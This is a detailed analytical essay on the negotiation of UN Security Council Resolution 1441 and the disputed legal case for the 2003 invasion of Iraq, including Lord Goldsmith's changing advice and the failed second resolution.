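Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, sent Tony Blair a negotiating plan on 14 September. He wanted the Council to find Iraq in material breach, which would help "provide the necessary legal cover". He also wanted a single resolution, because a two-stage procedure would give France and Russia a veto over military action. The text could not authorize "all necessary measures". Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the ambassador in New York, judged that phrase "simply a non-starter" with China, France and Russia. The United States would "adamantly oppose" any requirement for a further resolution. Straw advised starting with tough demands and expected the final wording on consequences to be less explicit.

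The first American and British draft, from late September, would have explicitly authorized force. CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq, published the text. Paragraph 10 defined false statements and failures to cooperate as a further material breach and added that "such breach authorizes member states to use all necessary means" to restore peace and security in the area. A breach would by itself have permitted force, which diplomats called automaticity. The draft offered Iraq no "final opportunity", and it would have let permanent members put their own representatives on inspection teams. The sponsors circulated it but never formally tabled it.

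France wanted the Council to pass a resolution on inspections first, then meet again to decide how to respond to any violation. Its ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, warned in an open debate in mid-October that an action "of uncertain legitimacy" could gravely damage relations with the Arab world.

The Americans gave up the express permission to use force, but neither they nor the British would accept an express requirement for another Council decision in return. The Iraq Inquiry found that Blair aligned Britain with Washington on this point between 2 and 17 October. Foreign Office lawyers, meanwhile, advised that the drafts did not permit force without a further decision. London told its New York mission on 21 October that the draft gave "a clear indication that further action will be for the Council". British ministers were therefore opposing the explicit statement of a requirement that their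 own lawyers thought the draft already contained.

France and Russia circulated their own drafts, and Colin Rowat, an economist at the University of Birmingham, compared them with the American one. The Russian draft left out the reference to Resolution 678, but the French draft kept it, so France, the main opponent of automaticity, had been willing to mention the 1990 authorization.

Negotiators also changed a verb in paragraph 12, which deals with what happens after a report of Iraqi non-compliance. Scoop's *Latest Draft UNSC Resolution On Iraq Inspections* shows a late draft in which the Council would meet to "restore international peace and security", the phrase used in Resolution 678. The final text replaces "restore" with "secure", the verb the Council had used in paragraph 34 of Resolution 687, where it undertook to take any further steps itself. The change fits the French and Russian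 aim of leaving the next step to the Council, though little can be inferred from one verb.

The more important verb was "consider", because several members had wanted the Council to *decide* what should follow a breach, but the sponsors agreed only that it would meet to consider the situation. The adopted text was the sponsors' third version. The Acronym Institute's *'Last Chance' for Peace as Inspectors Return to Iraq* (2002) described the negotiations as tortuous and nearly eight weeks long.

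### The clauses in dispute

The dispute over the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* turns on the preamble and six operative paragraphs:

- **Preamble.** The Council recalls that Resolution 678 "authorized Member States to use all necessary means" for its two purposes. It also recalls that it imposed the obligations in Resolution 687 as "a necessary step" towards restoring peace and security in the area.
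- **Paragraph 1.** Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, including those in Resolution 687.
- **Paragraph 2.** "While acknowledging paragraph 1", the Council gives Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and sets up stronger inspections.
- **Paragraph 4.** False statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declarations, and failure at any time to comply and cooperate fully, are a "further material breach". They "will be reported to the Council for assessment" under paragraphs 11 and 12.
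- **Paragraph 11.** The heads of UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must report any Iraqi interference or failure to disarm immediately.
- **Paragraph 12.** The Council will convene at once on receiving a report, "to consider the situation and the need for full compliance".
- **Paragraph 13.** The Council recalls "in that context" that it has repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

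Supporters of the revival argument read these clauses as steps toward reviving the 1990 permission. On this reading, the Council recalled that permission, found the breach that could revive it, gave Iraq one more chance to comply and defined in advance what would count as failing to do so. It then required only a meeting. Resolution 1441 did not need to repeat the words "all necessary means", because Resolution 678 already contained them.

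Opponents read the same clauses as a procedure that the Council controls throughout. On their reading, the inspectors report to the Council, the Council assesses and considers the situation, and the warning in paragraph 13 only repeats earlier warnings. They also argue that the Council attached no legal consequence to the breach in paragraph 1. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004), the law professor Michael Byers set out both readings at length and concluded that each was at least plausible.

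The preamble to Resolution 1441 helped address an old weakness in the revival argument, the doubtful link between Iraq's disarmament and the permission to use force. In it, the Council connected disarmament with restoring peace in the area, which was the second purpose of Resolution 678. But the Council was explaining why it had imposed the disarmament obligations in 1991, and it didn't add that states could enforce them by war.

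### What members said when they voted

Before the vote, Greenstock told reporters that the text was "not about triggers" and "not about automaticity". According to UN News' *Security Council discusses latest draft resolution on Iraq, plans further talks* (2002), he added that if Iraq did not comply, "we will deal with that in the second stage". He did not say what the second stage would require.

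The sponsors repeated the assurance in the chamber. At the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), John Negroponte, the American ambassador, said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and that if the inspectors or a member state reported a further breach, the matter would return to the Council for discussion. But he added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself or from enforcing "relevant United Nations resolutions". Greenstock likewise promised that a breach would return to the Council "for discussion as required in paragraph 12". He said that if Iraq chose defiance, Britain would ensure that disarmament was completed, and he trusted that other Council members would join it in doing so.

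Other members told the same meeting that the next step belonged to the Council, with varying degrees of precision:

- Mexico's representative said that force was valid only as a last resort, "with prior explicit authorization required from the Security Council".
- Ireland's said that it was "for the Council to decide on any ensuing action".
- Colombia's said that this was not a resolution to authorize force, "nor could it be at this time".
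- Syria's said that nobody should interpret any paragraph as permitting a state to use force, and that his government had voted in favour after receiving reassurances from the sponsors, France and Russia.
- France's said that the Council would assess how serious a violation was and "draw the appropriate conclusions".

Sergei Lavrov of Russia admitted that the wording was "not ideal" and warned against "the temptation of unilateral interpretation".

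On the same day, China, France and Russia (2002) said in a joint statement that Resolution 1441 "excludes any automaticity in the use of force". They welcomed the American and British speeches as "confirming this understanding". They added that after a report by the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA, it would be for the Council "to take a position".

Both camps could claim these statements because the two sides agreed only that a breach would not lead straight to war. The sponsors denied automaticity in the sense that a meeting would come first, while most of the others expected that meeting to produce a decision. When the three governments welcomed the sponsors' speeches, they acted as if both sides meant the same thing by automaticity, although Negroponte had just spelled out his reservation. Bush said publicly that day that the United States had agreed to discuss any breach "without jeopardising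 our freedom of action to defend our country".

The two sides also differed over who could start the second stage. Negroponte said that a member state could report a breach, while the joint statement mentioned only the heads of the two inspection bodies. The text allows both views, since paragraph 11 names those two officials but paragraph 4 does not specify who reports. A government that wanted war had reason to want the power to report a breach itself.

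Greenstock later told the Iraq Inquiry that only Mexico had been "absolutely explicit" in expecting a Council decision before any use of force. He inferred from the vaguer French and Russian statements that both governments knew the resolution did not clearly require one. The inference has some merit for France, which had fought for weeks over single words and yet used the vague phrase "take a position". But he understated what other Council members had said. Ireland's representative used the word "decide", and Syria's denied that the text permitted any state to use force. Greenstock also claimed that no other state had until then contested the legal basis of the 1998 bombing, but China and Russia had done so in the Council that December.

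Blair told the Inquiry that he had resisted French wording that would have required another decision, but had "never had a problem with another discussion". Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief lawyer, recalled the negotiation differently. He thought that he and the legal adviser in New York had both been clear that Resolution 1441 did not itself authorize force and that a second stage was needed. The question of what that stage required "only crystallised as a major issue" after the vote.

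### Did the finding of breach revive the permission?

The third claim of the revival argument is that the Council made the necessary finding in Resolution 1441. This is plainly true of paragraph 1. Ireland's representative, who wanted the Council to decide on any further action, said that Iraq had undoubtedly been in material breach as the Vienna Convention defines it. Members also knew how the sponsors understood "material breach", and the Council had avoided the term in 1996 and 1997 for that reason. Byers counts this knowledge among the best points in favour of the British and American reading. But members agreed to the term only together with the final opportunity, the reporting procedure and the sponsors' public assurances.

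The effect of the finding in paragraph 1 is harder to determine. If it revived the permission to use force at once and nothing suspended that permission, coalition states could have bombed Baghdad that afternoon, which would have made the final opportunity worthless. The British version of the argument, which Lord Goldsmith set out in 2003, was therefore that paragraph 2 suspended the effect of paragraph 1 while Iraq had its chance. The words "while acknowledging paragraph 1" give this slight support, since they connect the opportunity with the finding. On this view, the permission had been suspended in 1991, revived in paragraph 1 and suspended again in paragraph 2, although the Council mentioned none of these steps.

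Failure would then end the second suspension, but members disagreed about what counted as failure. Ireland expected the Council to apply the Vienna definition to any later breach, which would count only violations of an essential provision. Bush said that *any* non-compliance was serious because it would show bad faith. The wording of paragraph 4 is also unclear, because it joins false declarations and non-cooperation with "and", which could mean that either was enough or that both were required.

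The meeting required by paragraph 12 is another problem for the British reading. If Iraq's failure had already restored the permission, the discussion would add nothing in law. If it had not, a discussion without a vote could hardly restore it, because the Council grants permissions by voting. A defender can answer that the Council may attach any condition to a permission, including a duty to talk first, and that a meeting would give members a chance to stop the war. But to stop it they would have needed a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto.

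Six postgraduate lawyers at Oxford, supervised by the international lawyer Vaughan Lowe, developed this objection in evidence to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. *International Law Submission to the Iraq Inquiry* (Jimenez Kwast, Féliz and colleagues, 2010) points out that under treaty law a material breach does not automatically end or suspend an agreement, because the innocent party must still decide to act on it. The lawyers argued that this decision belonged to the Council, which had imposed the ceasefire, and that the Council had not taken it in Resolution 1441. They also objected that no state should have to fear that bringing a threat to the Council might become "a green light for an aggressor", as states would if an inconclusive discussion could release a right to attack.

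### The American opinion of 8 November

American government lawyers did not think paragraph 2 suspended the right to use force or affected it in any other way. On the day of the vote, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel completed a second opinion for the White House, *Effect of a Recent United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2002). John Yoo, a deputy assistant attorney general, signed it. He concluded that the United States already had authority to use force against Iraq and that Resolution 1441 did not alter that authority.

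Yoo argued that the Council ends a permission to use force either by terminating it expressly or by setting a time limit in advance, and that Resolution 1441 did neither. He accepted that some might read the "final opportunity" in paragraph 2 as a promise to wait, but he thought it could not repeal an existing permission without clear words. He read paragraph 12 as committing the Council to another meeting while leaving its past decisions intact. He considered the finding of material breach in paragraph 1 welcome support but legally unnecessary, because the United States could judge Iraq's breaches for itself. He added in a footnote that even if paragraph 2 did limit the use of force for a time, any Iraqi breach of Resolution 1441 would use up that opportunity.

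In the preamble, the Council recalled that Resolution 678 "authorized" force, and the past tense might suggest that the authorization was over. Yoo replied that the Council also recalled that Resolution 687 "imposed" obligations, which everyone agreed were still binding. This is a good answer, though it shows only that the past tense doesn't settle whether the authorization was still in force.

Yoo's reading of paragraph 2 is hard to reconcile with the assurances given in New York that morning. By his account, the United States could suspend the ceasefire "at any time" because of Iraq's earlier breaches, so the final opportunity gave Iraq no legal protection even if it cooperated perfectly. Negroponte's careful wording was consistent with this, since he promised a discussion after any new breach but did not promise to wait for one. But members who voted to give Iraq a last chance would have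 been surprised to learn that the United States thought it could lawfully attack before Iraq had used that chance.

The Office of Legal Counsel also attached a list of the Council's authorizations of force. The first entry is the June 1950 resolution on Korea, with a note that it "does not appear to have been terminated". Under the rule that authorizations last until the Council explicitly ends them, states could still attack North Korea, a problem Lobel and Ratner had already raised.

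Jimenez Kwast and colleagues started from the opposite presumption, that the Charter forbids force unless the Council clearly permits it, so silence leaves the ban in place. They noted that Resolution 1441 neither permits force nor requires further permission for it, and concluded that the general ban should apply. They gave weight to the removal of "all necessary means" from the September draft, which they described as a rejection by the Council, although the sponsors had withdrawn those words before any vote. The drafting history also supports the other side, because the sponsors successfully resisted a requirement for a further decision.

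The choice between the two presumptions depends largely on whether the permission survived the 1991 ceasefire. If it did, Yoo's demand for clear words of repeal has some force, and Resolution 1441 is the best evidence since 1994 that the Council still regarded the permission as relevant. If the ceasefire ended it, as the text of Resolution 687 more naturally suggests, members in 2002 had no reason to repeal it again. Recalling the old permission in the preamble was a poor way to grant a new one, especially when the sponsors had just removed an express grant from the draft. The Council's finding that Iraq was in material breach could revive the permission only if the first two claims of the revival argument were sound.

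### Ambiguity as damage control

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that drafting "fixes" had created deliberate ambiguities about how serious a failure had to be, who would determine that it was a material breach, and whether there would be a second resolution. Byers had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. He reasoned that governments had argued over a five-page document for eight weeks and would have ruled out one of the two readings if they could have agreed to do so.

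Earlier international texts had also been deliberately ambiguous. In Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the English text calls for withdrawal "from territories occupied", while the French refers to *the* occupied territories, and some delegates would accept only one version. The 1979 convention against hostage-taking neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force in another country, because its negotiators could not settle that question.

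Byers defended the practice as "legal damage control". Bush seemed set on removing Saddam Hussein, and in June and September 2002 his administration had claimed a broad right of pre-emptive self-defence against threats that were not yet imminent. A war justified only by that claim could have changed customary law if enough states supported it. Even without that support, it would have shown two traditional defenders of international law stretching the rules. An arguable Council mandate let the United States and Britain rest their case on resolutions specific to Iraq. France and Russia therefore had a reason to leave them a plausible argument while rejecting it themselves.

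He found support in press reports about February 2003. Levitte, by then ambassador in Washington, reportedly told Vice-President Dick Cheney that the two governments should "agree to disagree". Other French diplomats reportedly advised the Americans to rely on their own interpretation of Resolution 1441.

The evidence that members knowingly left their disagreement unresolved is stronger for the permanent members than for the elected ones. Syria relied on the sponsors' reassurances, and Cameroon's representative welcomed their statements that the resolution contained no traps. These governments may have been more realistic in private, but their speeches do not suggest that they meant to leave the United States a usable legal case for war.

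A more serious objection is that an ambiguous mandate favors the side that wants to fight. That side can simply act on its own reading, while the other must assemble nine votes to correct it and can still lose to a veto. In practice, the ambiguity therefore serves as permission for any permanent member with an army ready, and future Council members have reason to distrust assurances like those given on 8 November.

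It is also unclear how much damage the ambiguity prevented. Yoo's opinion relied on anticipatory self-defence as well as Resolution 678, so the American government kept the wider doctrine available. Byers himself saw that the harm might shift from the rules on self-defence to the rules of interpretation. Those rules would stretch if enough governments came to tolerate the American way of reading resolutions, which gives more weight to their purpose than to their words. He preferred Jochen Frowein's stricter approach, under which a resolution permits force against a state only where it does so clearly.

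Byers defended ambiguity only as a way to gain time when the alternative was no resolution, and he acknowledged its drawbacks. He noted that Council members became more careful about wording after the invasion. They drafted Resolution 1483, of May 2003, so tightly that it left little room to claim that the Council had retroactively approved the war.

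## 2003: legal advice, the failed second resolution and the invasion

In Resolution 1441 the Council promised to meet if Iraq failed to cooperate, but did not state whether it also had to vote before anyone used force. The American government had given its own answer on the day the Council adopted the resolution. The British government still needed an answer from Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, whose opinion settles legal disputes between departments. Three days after the adoption, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, he warned Jonathan Powell, Tony Blair's chief of staff, that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. In December, Downing Street officials told him they did not want his advice yet.

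### The draft of 14 January

Goldsmith gave Blair a draft opinion on 14 January 2003. He accepted the revival argument in principle, but thought that the last chance given to Iraq in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1441 acted as a "firebreak" that stopped the permission to use force from reviving at once. Whether it revived later therefore depended on what had to happen if Iraq did not take that chance.

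He found the answer in paragraph 4, which sent further breaches to the Council "for assessment". He wrote that without those words there would have been a good argument that the Council had authorized force in advance, but that the words seemed to require the Council to judge whether a breach was serious enough to justify war. Ministers had already accepted that trivial breaches would not count, so somebody had to decide which breaches were serious. If the Council only had to hold a discussion, states could attack even after most members had spoken against it.

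Goldsmith therefore concluded that Resolution 1441 did not revive the permission without "a further decision of the Security Council". That decision could take a modest form, such as a presidential statement. He thought the strongest argument against his view was that the sponsors had rejected French and Russian wording that would have made the need for a Council assessment plain. He answered that an interpreter should rely more on the text than on the negotiations that produced it.

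On 30 January, the day before Blair met President Bush in Washington, Goldsmith wrote to him again without being asked. Goldsmith had by then heard the opposite case from Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, but still thought a further Security Council decision was necessary. Blair underlined the conclusion and wrote beside it, "I just don't understand this." He later explained that Britain had expressly refused to accept such a requirement in the negotiations. Britain had indeed refused, but it had also failed to obtain a text that plainly ruled the requirement out.

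### The Foreign Office lawyers

Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief lawyer, gave the same advice more bluntly. On 23 January Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told Vice-President Dick Cheney that Britain would be "ok" if it tried for a second resolution and failed, as over Kosovo. Wood wrote to Straw the next day that Kosovo was no precedent. In 1999 Britain had relied on the need to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, and nobody had put a draft authorizing force to the Council, so none had been vetoed. He warned that using force against Iraq without the Council's authority "would amount to the crime of aggression".

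Straw replied, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He said international law was an uncertain field with no court to settle such questions, and he thought there was a strong case for relying on Resolution 678 and later events. Wood and his deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, later told the Iraq Inquiry that the lack of a court should make a government more careful about the law. Straw also complained that Wood had set out two possible views in his December instructions to Goldsmith, then claimed in January to have no doubt. The complaint is weak, because a lawyer can hold a firm view and still present both sides to the person who must decide. According to Wilmshurst, every Foreign Office lawyer working on the matter agreed with Wood.

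### What changed in February

Goldsmith named three influences on his change of mind. One was Greenstock, who told him that negotiators had settled paragraphs 11 to 13 before anyone proposed paragraph 4. France had wanted Iraqi misconduct to count as a further breach only "when assessed" by the Council, and had accepted the final wording with difficulty. Greenstock took this as evidence that the French saw a difference between the two versions.

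Straw made the case more forcefully in a letter of 6 February. He wrote that France, Russia and China had lost the argument over a second resolution and had received only "some procedural comfort" in return. He argued that Goldsmith's reading would give them "the very legal prize they failed to achieve" in the negotiations.

The third influence was a visit to Washington on 10 February, when Goldsmith met senior officials and lawyers from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department. They believed that the United States could already use force lawfully, and told him that their negotiators' one red line was any text that gave other Council members a veto over it. In their view any failure to cooperate was a material breach, and the inspectors were "reporters not assessors". They even thought the United States had already met the requirement for Council discussion, partly through Secretary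 of State Colin Powell's report to the Council on 5 February.

Two days later Goldsmith's office produced a draft that accepted for the first time that there was "a reasonable case" for using force without a further Security Council decision. He told the Inquiry he had found it hard to believe that such experienced negotiators had accidentally conceded the one thing that mattered to them.

Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, had little evidence that the French agreed that no second resolution was necessary. American lawyers looked for a French statement acknowledging this and found none. Goldsmith did not ask the French himself because he feared that Saddam Hussein would see it as a sign of weakness. Straw said that he would have arranged a conversation, and Sir John Holmes, then ambassador in Paris, thought that somebody could at least have asked on Goldsmith's behalf. Holmes also recalled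 that the French were careful never to state their legal position.

Akande, Milanovic, Wilde and colleagues (2010), a group of mostly academic lawyers, identified a further flaw in his reasoning in their submission to the Inquiry. The Americans held that they already had permission to use force, so they only needed Resolution 1441 not to remove it, while Britain needed the resolution to grant something. The American negotiators' success therefore did not establish that Britain had what it needed.

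Goldsmith had considered this difference and replied that if paragraph 12 required a further decision, it would bind the Americans too. He was right that the paragraph must mean the same thing for both governments. But his reply does not show which meaning is correct, and the Americans' confidence in their reading rested partly on a view of the law that he rejected.

### The advice of 7 March

Goldsmith's formal advice ran to 36 paragraphs. The public could not read it until April 2005, when a newspaper published it as *Full text: Iraq legal advice* (2005). He set out both readings of Resolution 1441 and called the text "ambiguous and unclear" about what should follow the Council's discussion. He advised that Britain would have good grounds to act if members indicated during that discussion that they favoured force and saw no need for another resolution. The legal position would be difficult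 if the Council was divided and adopted nothing.

In *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March* (Goldsmith, 2003), Goldsmith advised that the "safest legal course" was to obtain a further resolution. He accepted, however, that "a reasonable case can be made" that Resolution 1441 was "capable in principle" of reviving the permission without one. This argument would be sound only if Britain had "hard evidence" of non-compliance and non-cooperation. The inspectors' views would be "highly significant", and Blair would have to consider their latest reports "extremely carefully".

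Goldsmith thought the case was reasonable, but he was not confident that a court would agree, and thought it "might well conclude" that another Council decision was needed. British forces had fought on similarly arguable grounds in Desert Fox and over Kosovo, but under much less public scrutiny. He also listed ways opponents might bring the matter to court. The General Assembly could vote by simple majority to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which Britain could not block, and another state might sue Britain there. Campaigners might bring a case in the British courts, or somebody might attempt a prosecution for aggression.

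The advice gave the negotiating history much more weight than the January draft had, although Goldsmith warned that a court might not accept evidence of private talks with no agreed record. His main objection to the American reading was still that it would reduce the Council's meeting to a formality even if an overwhelming majority opposed force, but he dropped the conclusion he had drawn from this in January.

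### The second resolution

The United States, Britain and Spain had tabled a draft on 24 February. Its only substantive decision was that Iraq "has failed to take the final opportunity afforded to it by resolution 1441". Greenstock had designed it to be "thin on anything with which Council members could argue", and it did not mention force. Goldsmith advised that adopting it would still be enough to authorise force, because it would end the suspension created by Iraq's last chance. If adopted, the draft would therefore have provided a Council finding that, according to the fourth claim of the revival argument, states did not need.

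France, Germany and Russia proposed stronger inspections on a faster timetable instead. On 7 March Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and that verifying its disarmament would take months, not weeks or years.

The sponsors then offered a revised text. In the version the Iraq Inquiry reproduces, Iraq "will have failed" to take its final opportunity unless "the Council concludes" by 17 March that Iraq has cooperated fully. That conclusion would have needed nine votes and no veto, so either the United States or Britain could have blocked it alone. Members who voted for the text would have given up their power to decide later that Iraq had complied.

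Only Bulgaria clearly supported the three sponsors. They needed five more votes from six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France would vote against the draft resolution whatever the circumstances. The sponsors withdrew it on 17 March without a vote. British ministers blamed France, but the sponsors had never secured the nine votes that would have made a French veto decisive. In late February Blair had already discussed with colleagues the "distinct possibility" that they did not have a majority, according to the diary of his communications director, Alastair Campbell.

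Blair had prepared the public for a different outcome, in which most Council members supported action and one permanent member vetoed it. He told Parliament in January, and the BBC in February, that an "unreasonable" veto need not stop Britain. Goldsmith had advised that the Charter does not require vetoes to be reasonable, and Wood asked who was supposed to judge whether a veto was unreasonable. Blair later accepted that his statements were inconsistent with Goldsmith's advice, but said he had been making a political point.

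The legal significance of the failed attempt is less clear. Kirgis set out two readings in March 2003. By seeking a clearer permission, the sponsors could be said to have admitted that the existing one was inadequate, or they were simply working within the system as far as they could, as Washington had maintained since November. The second reading fits the United States fairly well, because it had never claimed to need the resolution. It fits Britain less well, because Goldsmith and the Foreign Office lawyers had all thought a further decision legally necessary at the end of January. In late February Goldsmith had also advised Downing Street not to give the impression that a second resolution was legally required, because that would weaken the case for relying on Resolution 1441.

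A withdrawn draft has no legal effect, so the withdrawal did not revoke any permission to use force that Resolution 1441 already gave. If Resolution 1441 instead required another decision, the Council had not made one.

### From a "reasonable case" to a parliamentary answer

According to the Iraq Inquiry, there was concern at a meeting on 11 March that the advice did not clearly indicate that war would be lawful. Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the chief of the defence staff, then asked Goldsmith for a clear answer on behalf of the armed forces, and the government's senior civil service lawyer did the same for officials. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that Britain could lawfully use force without a further resolution.

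Neither the text nor its history had changed in those six days. Goldsmith had first asked whether an argument was respectable, then which of two arguments was better. A lawyer can do that without contradicting himself, but a reader learns less from the second answer about the risk of being wrong.

The better view still depended on whether Iraq had committed further material breaches. On 14 March Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that it had, "as this is a judgment for the Prime Minister". A one-sentence reply the next day confirmed that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". The reply misquoted paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, replacing "implementation" with "interpretation".

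On 17 March Goldsmith published his position as a written answer to Baroness Ramsay in the House of Lords. In nine short steps he argued that authority to use force came from the combined effect of Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441. He stated that Iraq had plainly failed to comply, so the authority had revived. He added that if the Council had intended to require a further decision, it would have written that requirement into Resolution 1441. In January, however, he had found such a requirement in the resolution's words "for assessment".

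The answer left out much of what he had told Blair ten days earlier:

- that the revival argument was controversial and few academic lawyers accepted it;
- that a further resolution was the safest course;
- that a court might well disagree with him;
- that the inspectors' views mattered greatly to whether Iraq had failed;
- that Britain could not lawfully make regime change its objective.

It also stated that a material breach revives the permission, but did not mention the long-standing British condition that the Council must determine that a breach has occurred. Readers could not tell from it how evenly balanced the Attorney General had found the arguments.

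Wilmshurst resigned the next day, while Wood stayed in his post. She wrote that she could not agree that force was lawful without a second resolution, and that an unlawful war on such a scale amounted to the crime of aggression. The government at first withheld a passage in which she recalled that Goldsmith had let her office understand before 7 March that he shared its view, and that his position had then changed again into the official line. By the time Bindman's 2005 commentary *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* appeared, the full letter had become public and increased the pressure to release Goldsmith's advice.

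### The letters of 20 March and Australia's advice

The invasion began on 20 March, and the three governments reported it to the Council that day. Andru Wall, a US Navy lawyer, quotes the American letter in *Was the 2003 Invasion of Iraq Legal?* (Wall, 2010). The United States argued that because of Iraq's material breaches, "the basis for the ceasefire has been removed" and Resolution 678 authorized force. It cited the Secretary-General's remark of January 1993 as evidence that the Council had accepted this theory, and added that the action was necessary to defend the United States and the international community.

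Britain gave a narrower account. It relied on the Council's finding in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was in material breach, did not claim self-defence, and stated that its objective was "to secure compliance by Iraq with its disarmament obligations". Australia also relied on the Council's resolutions alone. Wall sees no significant difference between the three justifications and treats them as one coalition case. That is fair for the basic claim about Resolution 678, but it hides the disagreement over who had to determine that Iraq was in breach.

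Resolution 678 permitted force by states "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait", so the three governments also had to meet that description. Most of the ground troops entered Iraq from Kuwait, yet Kuwait told the Council that it "has not participated and will not participate in any military operation against Iraq". Wall, who defends the war, concedes that it is "a bit of a stretch" to call this cooperation. But he argues that the coalition had used force for purposes beyond protecting Kuwait for twelve years, and the Council had never formally objected.

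Unlike Britain, Australia published its legal advice before the fighting began. The prime minister, John Howard, tabled a memorandum of 12 March by two government lawyers, Bill Campbell and Chris Moraitis. They argued that Iraq's breaches had removed the basis of the ceasefire and that its conduct showed it did not accept the terms, so the authority to use force in Resolution 678 was active again. In their view, the Council could now remove that authority only by adopting a resolution requiring states to refrain from force. The United States or Britain could have vetoed such a resolution.

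William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, and his colleague Todd Buchwald published the main American defence later that year as "Preemption, Iraq, and International Law" in the *American Journal of International Law*. They placed the war within a wider discussion of pre-emptive force but based the legal case on Resolution 678. They argued that the Council had decided in advance what would count as a further material breach, and had then required only that members consider the matter. Because it relied mainly on the Council's own findings, this public American case was closer to the British one than the Justice Department's opinions had been.

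### Who could decide that Iraq had failed?

The United States claimed that each state may assess a breach for itself. Goldsmith wrote on 7 March that he was "not aware of any other state which supports this view", and the Foreign Office had made the same remark a year earlier. The context of his remark, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, shows that he meant only this claim, not the revival argument as a whole. Goldsmith noted that the UN's chief lawyer had taken the British view in an opinion of August 1992.

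Straw had told him on 20 February that Dutch and Australian government lawyers, like the Americans, thought Resolution 1441 a sufficient basis for war. That is compatible with his sentence, because a government can believe the resolution was enough without believing that each state may decide for itself that there has been a breach. The Australian memorandum, completed five days after his advice, came closer to the American view because it relied heavily on Iraq's conduct.

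In March 2003 Britain argued that the Council had already ruled on material breach in paragraphs 1 and 4 of Resolution 1441, and that it remained only to establish whether Iraq had failed to comply. Goldsmith thought this argument was strongest if paragraph 4 applied automatically, as the Americans said. But Straw had told Parliament in November 2002 that a material breach meant something significant, such as a pattern of behaviour showing that Iraq intended not to comply. Under that definition, someone had to judge how serious Iraq's conduct was, and Goldsmith accepted that on the British view "that can only be the Council".

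In March 2003 the inspectors were at work and Iraq was destroying missiles, but its cooperation was incomplete and its past declarations were unreliable, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether it had failed to comply. An obvious refusal, such as expelling the inspectors, might have left little to dispute. Christian Henderson, a lecturer at Oxford Brookes University, points out in *An Assessment of the UK's Legal Justification for the Use of Force* (Henderson, 2010) that the inspection bodies never reported a material breach, although paragraph 11 required them to report any failure to comply immediately. He concedes that one could perhaps make a reasonable case from the text alone, but argues that the text's meaning depends on what Council members collectively said about it.

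Wall's opposing argument has a good precedent in January 1991. When the deadline in Resolution 678 passed, the Council did not meet to find that Iraq had missed it, and states made that judgement themselves. But Resolution 678 set a deadline and expressly permitted force after it, and Iraq's army was still in Kuwait. Resolution 1441 set no deadline for Iraq's overall compliance and required failures to be reported to the Council.

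He also warns that a state winning a war would have little reason to accept a ceasefire if doing so ended its right to resume fighting. The Council can avoid that problem by stating explicitly that an authorization to use force remains valid, as it did in Resolution 686.

The fourth claim therefore fails on Britain's own premises. Britain said that the Council must find a sufficiently serious breach, but Blair made the final judgement that Iraq had failed to comply. The claim works if any coalition state could make that judgement, as the United States argued, but almost no other government had accepted that view and Britain had rejected it for years.

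### Could the permission cover removing a government?

On 17 March, Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Even complete disarmament would not have met that demand, so the ultimatum fits poorly with an authorization to enforce disarmament.

Goldsmith had advised in January, and repeated in March, that any force had to aim at enforcing the ceasefire terms, go no further than necessary and be proportionate to that aim. Britain could help to remove Saddam if that was a necessary and proportionate way to disarm Iraq, but "regime change cannot be the objective of military action". He told Blair to bear this in mind when considering targets and making public statements.

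The distinction between aim and method is sound. "All necessary means" does not exclude any method, and if a government will never give up its weapons, replacing it may be the only way to remove the weapons. But the states using force have to show that it is necessary, and Blix had just told the Council that verification would take months. American officials could answer that twelve years of deception had made further inspections pointless. That was a serious argument about Saddam's character, but it would have justified removing him at almost any point since 1991.

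Mary Ellen O'Connell, in her addendum to Kirgis, denies that Resolution 678 ever allowed states to change Iraq's government by force. She argues that it concerned Kuwait and security in the area, and notes that the Council affirmed Iraq's own sovereignty and political independence in Resolution 687. George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, described a similar limit in their memoir, writing that occupying Iraq in 1991 would have meant "unilaterally exceeding the United Nations' mandate". Wall considers their explanation political and says that the narrow view "quickly evaporated" once the no-fly zones began. But the zones left Saddam in power, and Britain had justified them on humanitarian grounds.

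The Council had explicitly authorized the removal of rulers before. In Resolution 940, of July 1994, it permitted states to use all necessary means to bring about the departure of Haiti's military leaders, but it never adopted similar wording for Iraq.

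## 2003 to 2016: how inquiries, courts, states and scholars judged the argument

On 26 March 2003, six days after the invasion began, the Security Council opened a public debate on it. The Arab League and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, had asked for the meeting. Dozens of states without a seat on the Council spoke over two days. Nobody put a draft resolution to a vote, so the Council made no decision.

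Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, called the war an illegitimate act of aggression. Russia and China also said it violated international law, while the three invading governments defended it. Dyhr's *Just War in Iraq 2003*, a master's thesis from the University of Copenhagen, reports that a broad majority in the Council wanted an immediate end to the war and considered it unlawful. That description fits the two days of speeches better than the Council's fifteen members, several of whom regretted the war without calling it illegal.

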